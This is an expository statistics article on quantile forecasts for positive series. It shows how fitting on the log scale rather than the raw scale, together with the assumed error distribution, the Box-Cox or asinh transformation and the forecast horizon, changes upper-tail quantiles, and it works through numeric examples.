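# Quantile forecasts for positive-valued series: fitting on the log scale or the raw scale, and what it does to the upper tail

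## Positive series, quantile forecasts and the two scales

A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should fall at or below with a given probability, written τ. For example, if a hydrologist's quantile forecast for tomorrow's river flow at τ = 0.9 is 400 cubic metres per second, the hydrologist puts the chance of a flow of 400 or less at 90%.

Many of the series people forecast with quantiles take only positive values, such as prices, river flows, infection counts and share volatility. Their values usually cluster at the low end and thin out slowly towards the high end. A forecaster can model these values directly, on the raw scale, or model their natural logarithms, on the log scale, and then exponentiate the forecast to return to the original units (back-transformation). The central forecasts from the two scales often agree, but according to the textbook section *Transformations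 and adjustments*, a transformation that makes little difference to the forecasts can still have a large effect on the intervals around them. The disagreement tends to be widest in the upper tail, the part of the forecast distribution above roughly the 90% quantile.

People use the upper tail of the distribution to make decisions. A reservoir operator deciding how much water to release before a storm needs a high quantile of the inflow, because an overtopped dam costs far more than wasted water. A shop setting its stock level needs a high quantile of demand if an empty shelf costs more than a leftover unit.

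### Quantiles and pinball loss

A forecast distribution gives a probability for every range of possible outcomes. If F(q) is the probability that the outcome is at or below q, the τ quantile is the smallest q for which F(q) is at least τ (Arellano 2009, *Quantile methods*). A few quantiles can summarize the whole distribution. OpenSTEF's *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a guide to open-source software for energy forecasting, describes sets such as the 5%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% quantiles, which show the distribution's shape without assuming it is normal or even symmetric. Two quantiles define an interval, such as the central 95% interval from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile.

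Forecasters both fit and judge quantiles with pinball loss, an absolute error with unequal weights on the two sides. For a forecast q and an outcome y it is

τ × (y − q) when y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below q.

When τ = 0.9 and the forecast is 100, an outcome of 120 gives a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, while an outcome of 80 gives a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. An outcome above the forecast therefore gives nine times the loss of an equal miss below it, which pushes the best forecast upwards.

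Expected pinball loss is smallest when the forecast q is the τ quantile. Suppose the forecaster raises q by a small amount. The loss rises by 1 − τ per unit for outcomes below q, which occur with probability F(q), and falls by τ per unit for outcomes above q. On average, the two effects cancel when (1 − τ) × F(q) = τ × (1 − F(q)), which simplifies to F(q) = τ. Koenker (2017) obtains this result in *Quantile regression 40 years on* by differentiating the expected loss.

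If the shop forgoes 9 euros of profit on each unit it cannot supply and loses 1 euro on each unit left over, its cost is ten times the pinball loss at τ = 0.9, and it should stock the 0.9 quantile of demand. The pinball loss fits the reservoir less well, because the damage from excess water need not rise in proportion to the excess. Taylor (2021) points out that a quantile gives no information about how far outcomes might exceed it. Two inflow forecasts can have the same 99% quantile even if the worst 1% of outcomes would be far more damaging under one than under the other.

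Modellers use pinball loss both to estimate parameters and to compare finished predictions. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, stress that this is true of consistent loss functions in general. They call a loss consistent for a quantity if forecasting that quantity minimises the expected loss. Scores for whole forecast distributions, such as the continuous ranked probability score and the weighted interval score, combine pinball losses across many quantile levels.

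### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below a quantile forecast, or inside an interval. If 108 of 120 monthly outcomes lie at or below their 0.9 quantile forecasts, coverage is 0.9, which matches the stated level. In *Parity Calibration*, Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023) repeat this count at 100 evenly spaced levels and average the absolute gaps between the stated and observed shares.

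Calibration is the broader agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat it as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, so it depends on the forecasts alone. They recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and one of their simulations shows why calibration alone is not enough. At each of 10,000 steps, a mean is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. One forecaster knows the current mean and forecasts a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. Another ignores the current mean and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' probabilities are right on average, but the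 informed forecaster's central 90% interval is about 3.3 units wide and the uninformed forecaster's is about 4.7.

Average coverage can also hide offsetting errors. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, describe the usual coverage check as relatively weak for this reason, and call for checks of calibration within particular circumstances, known as conditional calibration. Suppose a 0.9 quantile forecast for a river covers every outcome in the dry half of the year and only 80% of outcomes in the wet half. Coverage over the year is 90%, but the forecast is too low in the wet half, when it is most needed. Adding a constant margin to the median produces roughly this pattern whenever the spread of the series grows with its level.

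A 95% interval can have 95% coverage even when all of its misses are above the upper limit, so coverage alone doesn't show whether the upper limit is accurate. Allen and colleagues therefore require the correct probability of a miss on each side. When the series is skewed and the interval is symmetric, most misses are likely to be above the upper limit.

### Why positive series skew, and what logarithms do

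Positive series become skewed when their variation is large relative to their level, because the values then have little room below and no fixed limit above. The OpenSTEF guide gives the example of solar generation, where output cannot fall below zero and cloud cover skews the rest of the distribution. Positivity alone does not produce skewness. Air temperature in kelvins is always positive, but its distribution at a given place may be close to symmetric because zero is too far away to affect the variation.

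Compounding has the same effect. Many positive quantities, such as prices and epidemic case counts, change by proportions. Three successive increases by a factor of 1.5 take a series from 100 to 337.5, while three decreases by the same factor take it from 100 to 29.6. The rise is 237.5 units and the fall only 70.4, although the steps were equal in proportion.

Proportional changes also make the spread grow with the level. Let a typical error multiply or divide the expected value by 1.2. At a level of 100 the outcomes then run from about 83 to 120, and at a level of 1,000 from about 833 to 1,200, a range ten times as wide. Logarithms remove the difference. The logarithm of 100 is 4.605 and that of 1,000 is 6.908, and the error adds or subtracts log 1.2 = 0.182 in both cases. In symbols, let the outcome be Y = m × (1 + e), where m is the level and e is a percentage error whose distribution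 does not depend on m. Then

log Y = log m + log(1 + e),

and the last term has the same spread at every level. As Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, put it, an additive model for the logarithm corresponds to a multiplicative model on the original scale.

Small differences in logs are approximately percentage changes, and Duke University's *Data concepts* recommends reading them that way in business analysis. The approximation gets worse as the changes get larger. A log difference of 0.05 is a rise of 5.1%, but a difference of 0.5 is a rise of 65% and a difference of 1 is a rise of 172%. An error in the upper tail of a log-scale forecast is therefore much bigger in the original units than it looks in logs.

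The percentage error of some positive series changes with the level. For counts that follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, the variance equals the mean. The standard deviation is 10 at a level of 100 and 100 at a level of 10,000, so the relative error shrinks from 10% to 1%. Taking logs overcorrects in this case, because the spread then falls as the level rises. Gentler transformations include the Box-Cox power family, which covers the range between logs and raw values, and the inverse hyperbolic sine, which also accepts zeros.

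### The two workflows

The log-scale workflow has four steps.

1. Check that every value is positive. If the series contains zeros, add a constant to all values, because zero has no logarithm.
2. Take natural logarithms and fit the model to them.
3. Forecast the τ quantile of the logarithm.
4. Exponentiate that quantile, and subtract the constant if step 1 added one.

Forecasting software automates this sequence. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* describes how the program fits the model to the transformed series, computes the limits on that scale and applies the inverse transformation to them. The raw-scale workflow is shorter. The forecaster fits the model to the observed values and forecasts the τ quantile, which is already in the original units.

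In either workflow, a forecaster can obtain quantiles in two ways. One is to assume an error distribution, estimate its centre m and spread s, and calculate any quantile from those. The other is to assume no distribution and fit a separate equation for each quantile level by minimising pinball loss. The table uses normal errors as the example of an assumed distribution. In it, z is the τ quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.28 at τ = 0.9 and 2.33 at τ = 0.99), and x is a predictor such as yesterday's value.

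| Scale | Forecast from an assumed distribution | Forecast from a direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| Log | exp(m + s × z), with m and s estimated from log Y | exp(a + b × x), with a and b chosen to minimise pinball loss on log Y |
| Raw | m + s × z, with m and s estimated from Y | a + b × x, with a and b chosen to minimise pinball loss on Y |

When a forecaster assumes a distribution, the choice of scale determines the shape of the tail. Suppose the logarithm of a flow is normal with mean 4.605 and standard deviation 0.4. The 0.9 quantile of the flow is exp(4.605 + 1.28 × 0.4), or about 167. A normal distribution on the raw scale with the same mean and standard deviation as the flow (108 and 45) has almost the same 0.9 quantile, about 166. At the 0.99 level, however, the quantile is 254 with normality on the log scale and 213 with normality on the raw scale. Because the means and standard deviations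 match, this gap comes entirely from the scale on which the forecaster assumed normality.

A direct fit makes no such assumption, but the choice of scale still affects it through the form of the equation and the weight given to each error. A straight line on the log scale is a curve in the original units. Pinball loss also grows in proportion to the units. At τ = 0.9, an outcome 20% above a forecast of 100 adds 18 to the raw-scale loss, and an outcome 20% above a forecast of 1,000 adds 180. On the log scale, each adds 0.9 × 0.182, or 0.164. Periods when the series is high therefore have more influence on a raw-scale fit. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) derives the same proportionality for models trained on many series at once, and removes it by computing the loss on rescaled values.

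Direct fitting also lets the spread vary on the raw scale. In the quantile autoregression that Koenker describes, the coefficients on past values can differ between quantile levels. Suppose the median forecast is 10 plus 0.8 times yesterday's value, and the 0.9 quantile forecast is 10 plus 1.2 times yesterday's value. After a value of 100, the two forecasts are 90 and 130; after a value of 1,000, they are 810 and 1,210. The gap between them grows tenfold, from 40 to 400, without a log transform. A forecaster who instead assumes a distribution on the raw scale has to model the spread s as well as the centre to get the same behaviour.

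Direct fits have near-correct coverage on the data used to fit them. Koenker's account implies that with 200 observations, three coefficients including an intercept, and τ = 0.9, between 177 and 180 observations normally lie strictly below the fitted quantile. This holds on both scales, but it doesn't guarantee coverage on new data. Direct fits are weaker in the tail because they have few observations there. At τ = 0.99, only about two of the 200 lie above the fit. Arellano's formula for the sampling error of a quantile divides by the density of the data, so precision usually worsens towards the extremes. Fitting an assumed distribution uses all 200 observations, but the resulting quantiles will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

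Practitioners differ on whether to fit quantiles directly or estimate a full density. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), a paper on electricity demand, fits them directly, arguing that estimating a full density requires strong assumptions or demanding methods. *Quantifying uncertainty in forecasts* (2026), from the Norwegian grid operator Statnett, compared quantile regression, intervals built from past forecast errors and other methods for flows of reserve power between countries. It reported that the intervals differed wildly in how they responded to the data.

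### Equivariance

The final step of the log workflow relies on the equivariance of quantiles, which means that the τ quantile of an increasing function of Y is that function of the τ quantile of Y. For example, three equally likely outcomes of 10, 100 and 1,000 have a median of 100. Their logarithms are 2.303, 4.605 and 6.908, with a median of 4.605, and exponentiating 4.605 gives 100. Means do not have this property, since the mean of the three outcomes is 370 but the mean of their logarithms is 4.605, which converts back to 100.

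Arellano's proof uses the fact that an increasing function g preserves order. Y is therefore at or below its τ-quantile exactly when g(Y) is at or below g of that quantile, so both events have probability τ.

Quantile equivariance can fail when an increasing function has a jump. *Quantiles Equivariance* (Hosseini, 2010) gives an example in which Y is uniform between 0 and 1 and the function adds 5 to every value of 0.5 or more. The function maps the median of Y, 0.5, to 5.5, but the median of the transformed variable under the usual definition is still 0.5. The logarithm and the exponential have no jumps, so equivariance holds for them.

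A quantile computed on the log scale and transformed back can still differ from the raw-scale quantile if the calculation averages neighbouring observations. Hosseini finds the median of ten earthquakes' shaking amplitudes by the common rule of averaging the middle two. The result is 179,352 on the raw scale and 178,692 when the rule is applied to base-10 logarithms and the answer is transformed back. The difference is trivial in the middle of a sample, where neighbours lie close together, but it can be larger in the upper tail. If the top two observations are 1,000 and 4,000, their midpoint is 2,500 on the raw scale and 2,000 when computed from logs.

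## What a log-scale model implies about the upper tail

Exponentiating carries each quantile from the log scale to the original units exactly, so the upper tail of a log-scale forecast depends on the error distribution that the forecaster assumes for the logarithms. Let M be the median forecast in original units, and write the outcome as

Y = M × exp(σ × e),

where e is a symmetric error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error in logs. If q is the τ quantile of e, the τ quantile of Y is M × exp(σ × q). Two forecasters who agree on M and σ can still disagree about the tail, because they may assume different shapes for e and so use different values of q.

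### Normal errors

If the errors are normal, q is the standard normal quantile z, and Y is lognormal with quantiles M × exp(σz). For M = 100 and σ = 0.5, these quantiles are 190 at the 90% level, 266 at 97.5%, 320 at 99% and 469 at 99.9%.

The mean of this distribution is M × exp(σ²/2), or 113.3, and its standard deviation is 60.4. A raw-scale forecaster who assumes a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gets 191, 232, 254 and 300 at the same four levels. The two forecasts agree at 90%, as they did in the earlier example with σ = 0.4, but at 99% the lognormal forecast is now about a quarter higher than the normal one, up from about a fifth. The 2.5% quantile is 38 in the lognormal forecast and −5 in the normal one, which is impossible for a positive series.

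The gap opens because each extra unit of z adds 60.4 to the quantile from the raw-scale model but multiplies the quantile from the log-scale model by exp(0.5), or 1.65. When the log-scale model's quantile is 190, that is an increase of 123.

The two models agree at 90% partly because of the chosen σ. With matched means and standard deviations, their quantile curves cross at about the 84% level when σ is very small, at 90.5% when σ is 0.5, and at 95% when σ is 1. The gap above the crossing also depends on σ. With a median of 100 and σ = 0.1, the 99% quantile is 126 under the log-scale model and 124 under the raw-scale model, so a forecaster of a series that moves by a few per cent can ignore the difference. With σ = 1, the quantiles are 1,024 and 668.

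Choosing the wrong scale can make the upper quantiles too low or too high. If outcomes are lognormal with σ = 0.5, about 3.1% of them exceed the raw-scale 99% quantile of 254, and 1.4% exceed the 99.9% quantile of 300, fourteen times the intended 0.1%. If outcomes instead follow the raw-scale normal distribution, only about 3 in 10,000 exceed the lognormal 99% quantile of 320, and a reservoir operator who relied on that quantile would release water to prepare for floods that almost never happen.

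### Errors with heavier tails

Normality on the log scale is an assumption, and other error distributions give very different upper tails for the same σ. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the normal and tails that fall exponentially on both sides. Above the median, its τ quantile in logs is (σ/√2) × log(1/(2(1 − τ))), and exponentiating gives

M × (2(1 − τ))^(−σ/√2).

This is the log-Laplace forecast. The Student-t distribution has tails that fall only as a power of the distance from the centre, at a rate set by its degrees of freedom. The table compares these forecasts for a median of 100 and σ = 0.5 on the log scale, using a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom rescaled to the same σ.

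| Level | Normal on raw scale | Normal on logs | Laplace on logs | Student-t on logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −5 | 38 | 35 | 37 |
| 90% | 191 | 190 | 177 | 177 |
| 97.5% | 232 | 266 | 288 | 271 |
| 99% | 254 | 320 | 399 | 368 |
| 99.9% | 300 | 469 | 900 | 980 |
| 99.99% | 338 | 642 | 2,031 | 4,244 |

At the 90% quantile, the heavier-tailed forecasts are lower. For the same standard deviation, Laplace and Student-t errors put more probability near the centre and in the far tail, and less in between. A forecaster who checks only the 90% quantile could conclude that heavy-tailed errors lower all the high quantiles, even though they nearly double the 99.9% quantile.

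Over the last three rows, the probability of exceeding the quantile falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next. The raw-scale normal quantile rises by 46 and then by 38, so the increments shrink. The lognormal quantile rises by a factor of 1.47 and then 1.37, so the factors shrink. The log-Laplace quantile rises by a factor of 2.26 both times because it has a Pareto tail, where the probability of exceeding y falls as a power of y. The log-t quantile rises by a factor of 2.7 and then 4.3, so the factors grow.

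An exponential tail in log Y corresponds exactly to a Pareto tail in Y. Under Laplace errors, the probability that Y exceeds y is ½ × (y/M)^(−√2/σ) for any y above the median M, which with σ = 0.5 is a power of −2.83. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) describes the Laplace distribution as the logarithm of a "double Pareto" distribution, which has a power law on each side. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, uses this relation to make heavy-tailed data easier for generative models, taking logs to turn Pareto tails into exponential ones and exponentiating the generated samples to restore them. Lognormal tails, by contrast, fall faster than any power, so all their moments are finite.

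A log-Laplace forecast has a finite mean only if σ is below √2, about 1.41, and a finite variance only if σ is below 0.71. With σ = 0.5, its mean is 114.3, compared with 113.3 for the lognormal, but its 99.9% quantile is almost twice the lognormal's. It is therefore hard to tell from the mean forecast which tail the forecaster has assumed.

With Student-t errors on the log scale, the forecast distribution has no finite mean on the raw scale, whatever the degrees of freedom and however small σ is. The mean is an average of exp(σe), which grows exponentially in e, while the probability of a large e falls only as a power, so their product grows without limit and the average is infinite. Ferrari and Fumes (2016), in *Box-Cox symmetric distributions and applications to nutritional data*, classify the tail as heavier than any Pareto-type tail for any degrees of freedom. The quantiles are still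 finite, and at any fixed level they approach those of the lognormal as the degrees of freedom increase.

Ferrari and Fumes fitted several distributions to the intakes of 33 nutrients by 368 people. A Box-Cox transformation with Student-t errors was best or joint best for 26 of the nutrients by AIC, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The estimated degrees of freedom ranged from 2.2 for vitamin C to 196 for saturated fat, where normal errors were adequate. For energy intake, a misfit statistic that puts extra weight on the upper tail was 112 with normal errors and 1.8 with Student-t errors. These are single measurements on different people, so they test the shape of the distribution but provide little evidence about forecast errors over time.

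Economic growth rates are closer to forecast errors, since a simple forecast of next year's level is this year's level times a growth factor. *A Generalized Preferential Attachment Model for Business Firms Growth Rates* reports that firms' growth rates follow a Laplace distribution in the centre, with power-law tails. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a similar consensus for the growth of national output. It also cites work that fits output growth with a family whose shape parameter is 2 for the normal and 1 for the Laplace. If errors on the log scale follow this family, the exponentiated distribution has a finite mean when the parameter is above 1 and an infinite mean when it is below 1. Jose and Thomas list stock prices, exchange rates and company sizes among the quantities for which researchers have proposed log-Laplace models.

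It is hard to believe that a firm's sales or a country's output has an infinite mean. A power law fitted to growth rates describes the range of the data, and a forecaster who exponentiates it far beyond that range is relying on the formula alone. Within the range, however, the evidence against normal errors matters in practice. Suppose that errors are Laplace with σ = 0.5 and a forecaster uses the correct σ but assumes normality. Then 8.2% of outcomes exceed the forecast 90% quantile, 3.1% the 97.5% quantile, 1.9% the 99% quantile and 0.63% the 99.9% quantile. The forecast is too high at 90% and too low from 97.5% upwards.

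Heavy tails often come from a σ that varies between cases. Jose and Thomas describe log-Laplace distributions as mixtures of lognormals. If log errors are normal but their variance follows an exponential distribution, the errors as a whole are Laplace. If the variance follows an inverse gamma distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, the errors are Student-t. The firm data fit this account, because younger and smaller firms with few products make up most of the tails, and large firms with many products make up the centre. A forecaster who gives each firm its own σ may therefore find normal errors adequate, while one who uses a single σ for all firms would need a distribution with heavier tails.

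The error distribution also changes the estimates of M and σ. A normal fit gives every observation the same weight. In Ferrari and Fumes's formulas for Student-t errors with 5 degrees of freedom, an observation four scale units from the centre gets a weight of 0.29, compared with 1.2 for one at the centre. In a normal fit, a few outliers can inflate σ and raise every upper quantile, including the 90% quantile. A Student-t fit to the same data tends to keep the middle of the forecast narrow and put the outliers in the tail.

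### Uncertainty about σ

Forecasters have to estimate σ, and exponentiation increases the effect of estimation errors on the upper quantiles. Raising σ by 10%, from 0.5 to 0.55, raises the lognormal 99% quantile by 12%, from 320 to 359. Raising the raw-scale standard deviation by 10% raises the normal 99% quantile by less than 6%, from 254 to 268. A few observations near zero can inflate the estimate of σ by far more than 10%, because their logs are large negative numbers.

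A Bayesian forecaster accounts for uncertainty about σ by averaging over the values that are plausible given the data. The result is a mixture of lognormals with different spreads, so its tail is heavier than that of a single lognormal with a typical σ. When the logs are normal with unknown mean and variance, and the prior is standard, the forecast distribution for the next log value is Student-t, as *Bayesian Inference* (2010) derives. The forecast in original units is then log-t, even though the forecaster assumes normal errors on the log scale.

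In 1971, Arnold Zellner found that the lognormal median has a lognormal posterior distribution when σ is known and a log-t posterior when σ is estimated from the data, as Fabrizi and Trivisano (2011) recount in *Hierarchical Bayes Analysis of the Log-normal Distribution Under Quadratic Loss Function*. In *Bayesian Conditional Mean Estimation in Log-Normal Linear Regression Models*, Fabrizi and Trivisano (2016) note that their results extend readily to predicting a new outcome.

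The effect on the quantiles depends on the number of past observations, n. With Zellner's prior, proportional to 1/σ, the forecast of the log follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a scale of s × √(1 + 1/n), where s is the standard deviation of the past logs. The table gives the quantiles for a median of 100 and s = 0.5.

| Past observations | 97.5% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
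| 10 | 327 | 439 | 952 |
| 20 | 292 | 367 | 626 |
| 100 | 271 | 328 | 493 |
| σ known to be 0.5 | 266 | 320 | 469 |

Correcting for parameter uncertainty raises the 99% quantile by under 3% with 100 observations and by 37% with 10. If a forecaster with 10 observations skips the correction and simply puts s, the sample standard deviation of the logs, into the lognormal formula, about 2.7% of outcomes will exceed the 99% quantile, averaged over possible samples. The same undercoverage occurs with normal data on the raw scale, but exponentiation makes the required correction larger in original units. The problem directly affects capital charges in banking, where *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) considers lognormal losses whose log-scale mean and variance are both unknown.

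The infinite mean of a log-t distribution affects summaries that involve the whole tail, but the quantiles are still finite at every level below 100%, so a forecaster can report them. The average of simulated log-t outcomes does not converge as the number of draws grows. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of an exact log-t forecast is infinite for any outcome, because the score covers every level and the quantiles grow too fast as the level approaches 100%. The weighted interval score stays finite because it uses a fixed set of levels.

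Fabrizi and Trivisano trace the missing moments to the prior for σ². The usual choices, including the inverse gamma, put too much probability on very large variances. They propose a generalised inverse Gaussian prior, whose upper tail falls exponentially at a rate set by a parameter γ. In the regression model, the estimated mean outcome has a finite posterior mean only if γ² exceeds 1 + h, where h measures how unusual the new predictor values are. *Coarsened data in small area estimation* (2026), a Bayesian study of smoking behaviour, also uses a special prior to guarantee finite moments in its lognormal models. Fabrizi and Trivisano warn that the parameters of such priors can have a considerable effect in small and moderate samples.

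### How the upper tail grows with the horizon

The choice of scale matters more at longer horizons because the forecast's spread grows. In a random walk in logs, each period adds an independent error with standard deviation σ to the logarithm. After h periods the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ√h, and with normal errors the 97.5% quantile is exp(1.96σ√h) times the median. For a random walk on the raw scale with the same initial spread, the 97.5% quantile is (1 + 1.96σ√h) times the median.

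The two formulas give almost the same quantile when σ√h is small. Quadrupling the horizon doubles the distance between the quantile and the median in the additive walk, but squares the ratio between them in the log walk. With σ = 0.1, the log walk's 97.5% quantile is 2.66 times the median after 25 periods and 7.10 times after 100, while the additive walk's is 1.98 times the median after 25 periods and 2.96 times after 100. The additive walk's 2.5% quantile is well below zero at 100 periods.

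In a stationary log-scale model, the spread of the forecast levels off as the horizon grows, because the logarithm is pulled back towards a long-run average and old errors fade. If a fraction φ of each deviation carries over to the next period, the variance of the log forecast after h periods is σ²(1 − φ^(2h))/(1 − φ²), which approaches σ²/(1 − φ²). With σ = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, the 97.5% quantile never exceeds 1.57 times the median.

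Uncertainty about the growth rate has the opposite effect and widens the forecast distribution. If the forecaster estimates average growth per period from n past changes in the log, the estimate has a standard error of σ/√n. The same error recurs in every future period, so after h periods its standard deviation is h × σ/√n. This grows in proportion to h, while the standard deviation of the accumulated random shocks grows only with √h. The total variance is σ²(h + h²/n), and the two terms are equal when h = n. The table uses n = 100.

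| 97.5% quantile as a multiple of the median, σ = 0.1 | 1 period | 25 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive random walk on the raw scale | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.96 |
| Random walk in logs | 1.22 | 2.66 | 7.10 |
| Stationary model in logs, φ = 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Random walk in logs, growth rate estimated | 1.22 | 2.99 | 16.0 |

At 100 periods the three log-scale models differ by a factor of ten, more than the log and raw random walks do. The three models have nearly the same spread one period ahead, so a test of one-step quantiles can hardly tell them apart. If the growth rate itself follows a random walk, as it can in an epidemic, the forecast widens even faster, because the variance of the log grows with the cube of the horizon.

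These multiples are relative to the median, which depends on what the forecaster means by "no change". If the median of a log random walk stays at 100, its mean rises by a factor of exp(σ²h/2), reaching 165 after 100 periods with σ = 0.1. A forecaster of a share price may prefer to hold the mean at 100. The median then falls to 61, and the 97.5% quantile is 431 instead of 710. The assumption about drift can therefore change a distant upper quantile as much as the shape of the errors does.

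The shape of the one-period log-scale errors matters less as the horizon grows, provided that the errors are independent and have a finite variance. Their sum approaches a normal distribution, so the outcome approaches a lognormal one. For example, 25 independent Laplace errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, have a sum with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the median outcome is 100, the 99% and 99.9% quantiles are about 325 and 490, compared with 320 and 469 for a lognormal distribution and 399 and 900 for a single Laplace error with the same standard deviation. Long stretches of high volatility slow this convergence because large errors cluster.

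A random horizon can prevent the outcome from being lognormal. *Deformation of power law in the double Pareto distribution* (2024) starts from geometric Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk in logs, and replaces the fixed observation time with an exponentially distributed one, which makes the outcome double Pareto. Suppose a retailer forecasts what a product's monthly sales will be when the retailer withdraws it. Sales start at 100, and log sales follow a random walk with a monthly standard deviation of 0.1 and no drift in the median. If withdrawal comes after exactly 25 months, the forecast is lognormal with σ = 0.5 and its 99% quantile is 320. If the time to withdrawal is exponential with a mean of 25 months, the forecast is log-Laplace with the same σ and the quantile is 399. The shocks need not be normal. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven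 by Markov multiplicative processes* cites a theorem that sums of many kinds of shock approach the Laplace distribution when the number of periods is geometrically distributed with a large mean.

### Tails between the log and the raw scale

The Box-Cox transformation (y^λ − 1)/λ, which runs from the log at λ = 0 to the raw scale at λ = 1, gives a forecaster intermediate tails. Ferrari and Fumes use a version scaled by M, in which the τ quantile with normal errors is

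M × (1 + σλz)^(1/λ) when λ is not 0, and M × exp(σz) when λ is 0.

When λ is positive, the formula needs an adjustment because a positive outcome requires 1 + σλz to be above zero. The normal distribution therefore has to be cut off below z = −1/(σλ). With σ = 0.5, this removes 2.3% of the probability at λ = 1 and about 0.003% at λ = 0.5. The cut-off has only a slight effect on the upper quantiles. Ferrari and Fumes build it into the distribution, but many users of the Box-Cox transformation ignore it.

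The inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh, is a second compromise. The forecaster divides the series by a constant θ, applies asinh and assumes normal errors with standard deviation s. The quantiles in original units are θ × sinh(a + sz), where a is the centre on the transformed scale. The resulting distribution is Johnson's SU, which *Flexible modelling in statistics* (2014) credits to a 1949 paper. It allows negative values, which is useful for electricity prices, and *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) includes it among its candidate distributions.

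In the next table, every forecast has a median of 100 and the same spread near the median, equivalent to σ = 0.5 on the log scale. The raw-scale quantiles are lower than in the earlier comparison, where the normal distribution had the same mean and standard deviation as the lognormal. The figures ignore the Box-Cox cut-off.

| Transformation, normal errors | 90% | 97.5% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
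| None (λ = 1) | 164 | 198 | 216 | 255 |
| Box-Cox, λ = 0.5 | 174 | 222 | 250 | 314 |
| asinh, θ = 100 | 177 | 231 | 266 | 353 |
| Box-Cox, λ = 0.25 | 181 | 240 | 278 | 369 |
| Log (λ = 0) | 190 | 266 | 320 | 469 |

Within the Box-Cox family, the upper quantiles fall steadily as λ rises. Freeman and Modarres (2006), in *Inverse Box-Cox*, use a quantile measure of skewness to show that λ orders the whole family. According to Ferrari and Fumes, the log density far out in the tail falls in proportion to y^(2λ). This gives a normal tail at λ = 1 and an exponential tail at λ = 0.5. For λ between 0 and 0.5, the tail is heavier than exponential but lighter than any Pareto tail, so all moments are finite. At λ = 0, the lognormal case, the log density falls with the square of log y.

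When λ is negative, the upper tail is instead Pareto, with a power of −|λ|, whichever of the usual error distributions the forecaster assumes. At λ = −0.5, the 99% and 99.9% quantiles in the example are about 570 and 1,900, and the mean is infinite. A forecaster who lets software choose λ without restriction can produce such a forecast unintentionally.

Software usually chooses λ from the bulk of the data. Petropoulos and colleagues describe a popular method by Guerrero that splits the series into blocks and picks the λ that makes the relative variation most similar across them. The method is designed to stabilise the spread, and it affects the tail of the forecast only as a side effect. Changing λ from 0.25 to 0 might make little difference to the stability of the spread in a short series, but it raises the 99.9% quantile from 369 to 469. The choice of scale also affects extreme value methods,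 which model only the largest observations. In *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010) estimated a 100-year wave height of 14.66 metres from heights and 16.27 metres from squared heights.

A positive λ has a larger effect when the errors are heavy-tailed. With Student-t errors on logs, the forecast has no finite mean. With a positive λ and ν degrees of freedom, Ferrari and Fumes's results give a Pareto tail with a power of −λν. For λ = 0.5 and ν = 5, the power is −2.5, so the mean and variance are finite. The forecaster can therefore keep heavy-tailed errors, which may fit the data better, without the extreme growth of the log-t quantiles.

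The asinh forecast has a lognormal tail. For large x, sinh(x) is close to exp(x)/2, so the upper quantiles approach (θ/2) × exp(a + sz), which is the lognormal formula with s in place of σ. All moments are therefore finite, and *Compositionally-Warped Gaussian Processes* (2019) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance. *Asymmetric Errors* (2024) describes the normal and lognormal distributions as limiting cases of the Johnson system, to which SU belongs. Pachebat's transformation, sign(x) × log(1 + |x|), behaves the same way for large values.

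θ determines how soon the lognormal behaviour sets in. In the example, θ = 10 gives a 99% quantile of 319, almost the same as with logs, and θ = 1,000 gives 217, almost the same as with no transformation. If the forecaster applies asinh without first dividing by θ, the choice of units has the same effect, and the transformation is closer to a log for prices in cents than for the same prices in euros. With θ = 100, matching the spread at the median requires s = 0.35, so the tail is lognormal with a smaller σ than in the log forecast.

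The type of tail can also be a poor guide to which model gives the higher forecast at the quantile levels people use. The asinh model has a lognormal tail, which is heavier than any Box-Cox tail with a positive λ and normal errors, so its quantiles must eventually exceed those for λ = 0.25. In the example, the Box-Cox forecast is higher at 99% and 99.9%, and the asinh forecast overtakes it only where the chance of a higher outcome is less than one in a million.

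## What back-transformation preserves, and why fitted quantiles still differ

Two forecasters can fit the same quantile level to the same data, assume no error distribution, and still report different upper quantiles because one works on the log scale and the other on the raw scale. The difference arises because the choice of scale affects the fit. Exponentiating the log-scale quantiles does not cause it, since that leaves their coverage unchanged.

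### Coverage

Let q be a forecast of the τ quantile of log Y. The logarithm is increasing, so Y is at or below exp(q) exactly when log Y is at or below q, and the two probabilities are equal. In a back-test, the same outcomes therefore fall at or below their forecasts on the log scale and in original units.

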